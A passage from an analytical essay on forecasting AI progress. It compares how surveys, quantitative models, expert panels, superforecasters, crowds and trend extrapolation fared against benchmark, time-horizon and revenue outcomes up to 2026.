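The median gives a narrower distribution than the mean because it doesn't depend on how extreme the minority's answers are. A few people give high probabilities for early dates, which makes the mean distribution start earlier, and a few give low probabilities even for distant dates, which makes it finish later. None of these dates shows how much the respondents disagree. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. Yet only 10% of those who answered a separate question thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing.

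Whether opinion appears to have changed can depend on whether responses are summarised by their mean or their median. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome from human-level AI fell from 14% to 9%, while the median did not change.

The choice of fitted curve matters much less. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, but switching to curves that pass through every point barely changed the group forecast.

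The surveys also have ordinary reproducibility problems. The original analysis ran in notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order, until Adamczewski wrote new code and released it with the data. The new code gave the same date for tasks, but 2110 instead of 2116 for occupations. AI Impacts had already moved the 2022 median for tasks from 2059 to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning. These differences are smaller than the 17-year gap between answers to the two versions of the question.

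### Which of these problems models avoid

An explicit model produces one distribution of dates, so its answers are consistent whether a question fixes the probability and asks for the year or fixes the year and asks for the probability. People's answers to these questions often differ. A model that builds occupations out of tasks would also have to put the dates for automating all tasks and all occupations close together, or include an explicit reason for a 69-year gap.

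Models also depend on how milestones are defined, and Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model use different ones. Models also combine opinions, often without anyone treating this as a choice. Lifland assigned 45% of the AI 2027 simulations to steady doubling and 45% to superexponential growth, so the share of runs that finished by a given date was a weighted mean of the probabilities under each kind of growth. Using the median or the geometric mean of odds instead would have given a different result.

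People also supply many of a model's inputs, and the wording of a question can affect those answers too. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put AI's current uplift at 2 and expected the part above 1 to double every 5 months, which implies an uplift of 17 after 20 months and leads to an automated coder in 21 months. If a forecaster with the same starting point were asked for the uplift in 20 months instead of the doubling time, and answered 6, the implied doubling time would be 8.6 months and the automated coder would arrive 15 months later. Modellers could borrow AI Impacts' method and ask for each important guess in two forms, preferably from different people, before running the simulation.

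## Models and human judgement scored against the same outcomes

A model can give more consistent forecasts than people and still be less accurate. A fair comparison requires both to forecast the same question at about the same time, before anyone knows the outcome. Few forecasts of AI progress meet that standard. Most existing comparisons are between people and other people, or between people and a simple rule such as assuming that nothing will change.

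### Early forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. Two of the benchmarks tested language models: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. For the end of June 2022, the forecasts and results were:

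| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising deliberately altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The MATH miss depended on timing, because Google's Minerva model raised the record from 7% to 50% on the day the question closed. If Minerva had appeared a day later, the forecast would have been about 6 percentage points too high.

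Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, was at the 66th (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, although they had an extra month of information. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had already pointed out that combining two existing techniques should give about 74%. One participant thought Hypermind's results were poor partly because the site limited how wide forecasts could be.

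For MATH, Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how much each could add. He found a total gain of 14 points easy to imagine, and the actual gain was 19. Because he had written down his reasons, he could check them too. He had named most of the important sources but forgotten that the next models would train on more data.

Steinhardt also ranked the AI experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament below himself and Metaculus, and the tournament's superforecasters below the experts. This comparison was less fair because the tournament had asked about 2024, so he had to judge its forecasts by what Metaculus users expected in 2023.

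### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

Real outcomes later supported the second part of that ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. Four were about AI test results, and these are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
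|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If they count as one piece of evidence, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

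The superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The tournament also covered climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The experts in each field expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Their advantage on AI may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to expect rapid progress in one's own field.

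The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people with two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that continues the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of their answers was much more accurate than a typical individual, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. These results cover all 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Simple rules do well on such questions, so the results do not establish that trends beat people on AI, where assuming no change would have failed badly on the test scores.

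Short-run accuracy also does not help much in choosing whose long-range views to trust. In the tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk.

### The expert panel and Todd's review

Since 2025 the same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI scientists, economists and other specialists for forecasts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined the panel in August 2025. In his October 2026 review, Todd scored his own forecasts and those of several other groups:

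| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

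Todd was more optimistic about progress than most of the panel on both benchmarks. He did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. He also treated a rise in scores from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

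Forecasters did worst on research mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

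People whose median is 2054 can still give some probability to 2026, so the size of their error depends on how they spread their probabilities over the years. If the yearly chance was constant, the survey's median implies about a 4% chance by September 2026, and the panel's 60% by 2040 implies about 6%. That difference is too small to mean much, particularly as the panel's question also counted substantial help.

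The forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon allow a more direct comparison with a trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the panel's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026. These are the horizons expected at the end of the year, next to what steady doubling from 1.5 hours would give:

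| Forecast | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public (median) | 3 hours |
| Experts (median) | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters (median) | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days, METR's January estimate for models since 2023 | 5.8 hours |
| Todd, in an earlier forecast | 6 hours |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts almost exactly matched METR's original trend, although METR had published a faster one in January. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In October, Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours was on track.

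The experts' longer-range forecast implied even slower progress. Their median date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030, but doubling every 7 months would reach it in September 2027. If the horizon was 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and did not reach 8 hours until 2030, each doubling would take more than two years. Probably few of the experts had such a sharp slowdown in mind. As in the surveys of AI researchers, asking for a date seems to have produced a different forecast from asking for a value. On this question the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, with a median of 2028.

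Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, says large effects have not appeared. They were right, but anyone who assumed no change would have been right too.

Some of the panel's questions are hard to interpret even once the outcomes are known. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that respondents probably misread one long question that mixed their beliefs about AI progress with their beliefs about the panel's accuracy. The organisers corrected their description of the question but said the problem did not affect their main findings.

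### A statistical model and a crowd on the same benchmarks

The closest thing to a fair contest between a model and people comes from forecasts for the end of 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to predict that year's results, and 421 people answered. Pimpale and colleagues had made statistical forecasts for several of the same benchmarks, including the two below, at around the same time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the crowd's medians and the outcomes:

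| Benchmark | Statistical model | Crowd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% in January 2026 | 88% at the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts | Expert level around December 2026 | 1.1 at the end of 2025 | 1.13 at the end of 2025 |

The model and the crowd had almost the same error on SWE-bench Verified, and the crowd did better on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench comparison is less exact because the result covers only five of the seven tasks. Two benchmarks are far too few to decide which method is better.

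On the survey's other benchmarks, the crowd predicted 40% for FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, and guessed too low on computer use and cybersecurity. Its FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than the one Todd made months later for the end of 2026. But the respondents were unusual. AI Digest found them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

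People who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later. Accurate short-run forecasts of benchmarks were therefore little evidence for either group's long-range predictions.

The crowd did much worse on revenue. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn at a combined rate of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, but that explains at most part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion.

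### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra's January 2026 forecast of METR's longest time horizon at the end of the year can be compared directly with a trend. She explains that the long-run trend, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours, implied a little under 20 hours, and that she raised her median to 24 because recent growth might be faster. In March, after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she raised her guess again, to more than 100 hours.

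The doubling times that METR calculated from its original tasks give three trends to compare with her judgement. The last column shows where each forecast would have been on 20 November if growth had been steady:

| Forecast | End of 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019 (doubling every 196 days) | 20 h | 17 h |
| Cotra, January | 24 h | 20 h |
| Trend since 2023 (165 days) | 26 h | 22 h |
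| Trend since 2024 (109 days) | 62 h | 48 h |
| Cotra, March | over 100 h | over 75 h |

Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours on that date. The trend since 2023 was closest, and Cotra's January forecast was almost as close. Both were more accurate than the long-run trend, but METR's change of tasks could easily have altered the order. In January, Cotra's judgement was mostly about how much weight to give the recent data. Anyone who chose a trend line had to make the same decision, and the choice of starting year changed the forecast much more than her adjustment did.

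Her March guess looks far too high, at least on the new tasks. The Opus 4.6 measurement was weak evidence for such a large revision, because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The long-run trend would have predicted about 6 hours for that model, which is just inside the interval.

Cotra also revised her guess because AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take people weeks or months. She argued that long projects usually break down into shorter tasks, so an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any length. An extrapolation of METR's data would include neither point. She had warned that METR might struggle to build tasks that could measure such long horizons, so the 27-hour figure may not be a fair test of her guess.

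### Whether adjusting a model's output helped

Lifland twice chose a later median than his model gave, first for the AI 2027 model and then, in December 2025, for its successor. If we judge a median by its distance from the actual date, an adjustment helps only if the event falls on its side of the midpoint:

| Model and milestone | Model's median | Lifland's median | The adjustment helps if the milestone comes after |
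|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 model, superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 | About late 2029 |
| AI Futures Model, automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | About late 2031 |

Neither milestone has arrived, so nobody can score the adjustments yet. In December 2025 Lifland thought the first adjustment looked right. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues listed his median for an automated coder as January 2030. If that date is right, the first adjustment improved his forecast and the second made it worse. In November they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That milestone normally comes after automated coding, so if they are right, both adjustments made his forecast worse. These are comparisons of old forecasts with newer ones, which may also be wrong.

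In December 2025, Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the model over his intuition that automated coding was at most five years away. By August 2026 he had moved his median about two years earlier, so by his later estimates he would have done better to give his intuition more weight.

Lifland's main reason for choosing later dates was that the model probably contained unknown mistakes. That is a better reason for widening the range than for moving the median later. Corrections to the AI 2027 model had moved its dates later, while better data on algorithms moved the dates from Biological Anchors and Davidson's model earlier. Lifland also adjusted toward faster progress, raising the chance of superintelligence within three years of an automated coder from 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production.

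### Whether trend extrapolation has the better record

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that forecasts from quantitative trends have a better record than intuition alone. It thinks forecasts based on computing power have done surprisingly well, and singles out three people who compared computers with the brain: Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

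| Forecaster | Made in | Human-level AI expected | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | 22 |
| Moravec | 1999 | 2040 | 41 |
| Kurzweil | About 2000 | Late 2020s | Almost 30 |
| Legg | About 2000 | Late 2020s | Almost 30 |

Moravec's first forecast was wrong, and the other three are still open. Kurzweil's and Legg's look impressive mainly because many forecasters now expect human-level AI around the dates they gave. If it arrives in 2040 instead, Moravec's second forecast will look impressive. Cotra's 2020 report later used similar methods and gave 2050, while Davidson's model gave about 2040. These dates span four decades, so at least one is likely to end up close.

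The group says these three did well compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said, but it does not score those contemporaries. Sarma and colleagues mention one possible benchmark, a historical tendency to predict human-level AI in 15 to 25 years. Anyone following that tendency in 2000 would have named a date between 2015 and 2025, so Kurzweil and Legg did better by choosing a later one. Moravec's 1988 forecast was 22 years ahead, within the 15-to-25-year range, so his calculation gave him no visible advantage.

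In each calculation, the forecaster combined the computing trend with an estimate of how much computation the brain performs, and assumed that matching that amount would be enough. The term "trend extrapolation" therefore makes the result sound more mechanical than it was.

Even a forecast from test scores can depend on one choice. The best FrontierMath score at the end of 2024 was 2% before OpenAI announced o3 and 24% afterwards. A year later it was 40.7%. If we fit an S-shaped curve from either starting point to the later score and extend it to the end of 2026, we get:

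| Starting score | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 96% |
| 24% | 60% |

Models had reached 94% by September, so the first curve did very well and the second did badly. A forecaster might reasonably have preferred the second because its starting point was more recent. The evidence supports a modest version of the group's claim. Recent trends would have corrected many of the low forecasts of 2025 and 2026, including the panel's forecast of the 80% horizon, but people still had to choose which trend to use.

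None of the contests described here included a structural model like the AI Futures Model. Its predecessor forecast some quantities that people also forecast, but the forecasts were rarely directly comparable. For example, the AI 2027 scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. The superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion was for two companies at the end of the year, so we would learn little about the methods by comparing the errors.

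### Which forecasts get scored

How accurate forecasters appear depends heavily on whose predictions are checked. Todd concludes that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the public predictions it considers loudest. Of the five it had settled by September, only one was correct. The other four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The Ledger also counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd treats it as nearly right.

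Reviewing forecasts before their deadline can also make them look too low. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives medians for ten year-end benchmark scores, so that about five scores should finish above their medians and five below. By October, perhaps three scores have already passed their medians. Record scores can't fall, so those three medians are certain to be underestimates, but none of the other seven can yet be confirmed as an overestimate. Todd's review has some of this bias because he counts revenue forecasts that companies had already beaten, while his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies, which he thinks may be too high, stays open until December. But the effect can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath.

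Most of these forecasts also cover the same period of unusually fast progress, so anyone who tends to expect rapid change will look skilful, whether or not they could have recognised a slowdown. If the errors on ten AI questions have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the ten contain about as much information as two independent questions. After each surprise, people may pay more attention to whoever predicted it. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's success in mathematics, but one correct forecast picked out afterwards is weak evidence of Schmidt's general accuracy.

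Who takes part also matters. Steinhardt was unimpressed by AI experts' forecasts in 2022 but more impressed a year later. He suggests that experts who register forecasts may forecast better than the average expert, and that people take more care over a formal prediction with a small reward than over a casual remark.

Forecasters who do well on one subject may not do well on another. An earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts for Open Philanthropy found that people underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Similarly, Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for 2026 mostly came true, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo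 expects politics and the economy to matter more from now on, which would make a good record on capabilities less useful.

Other questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.
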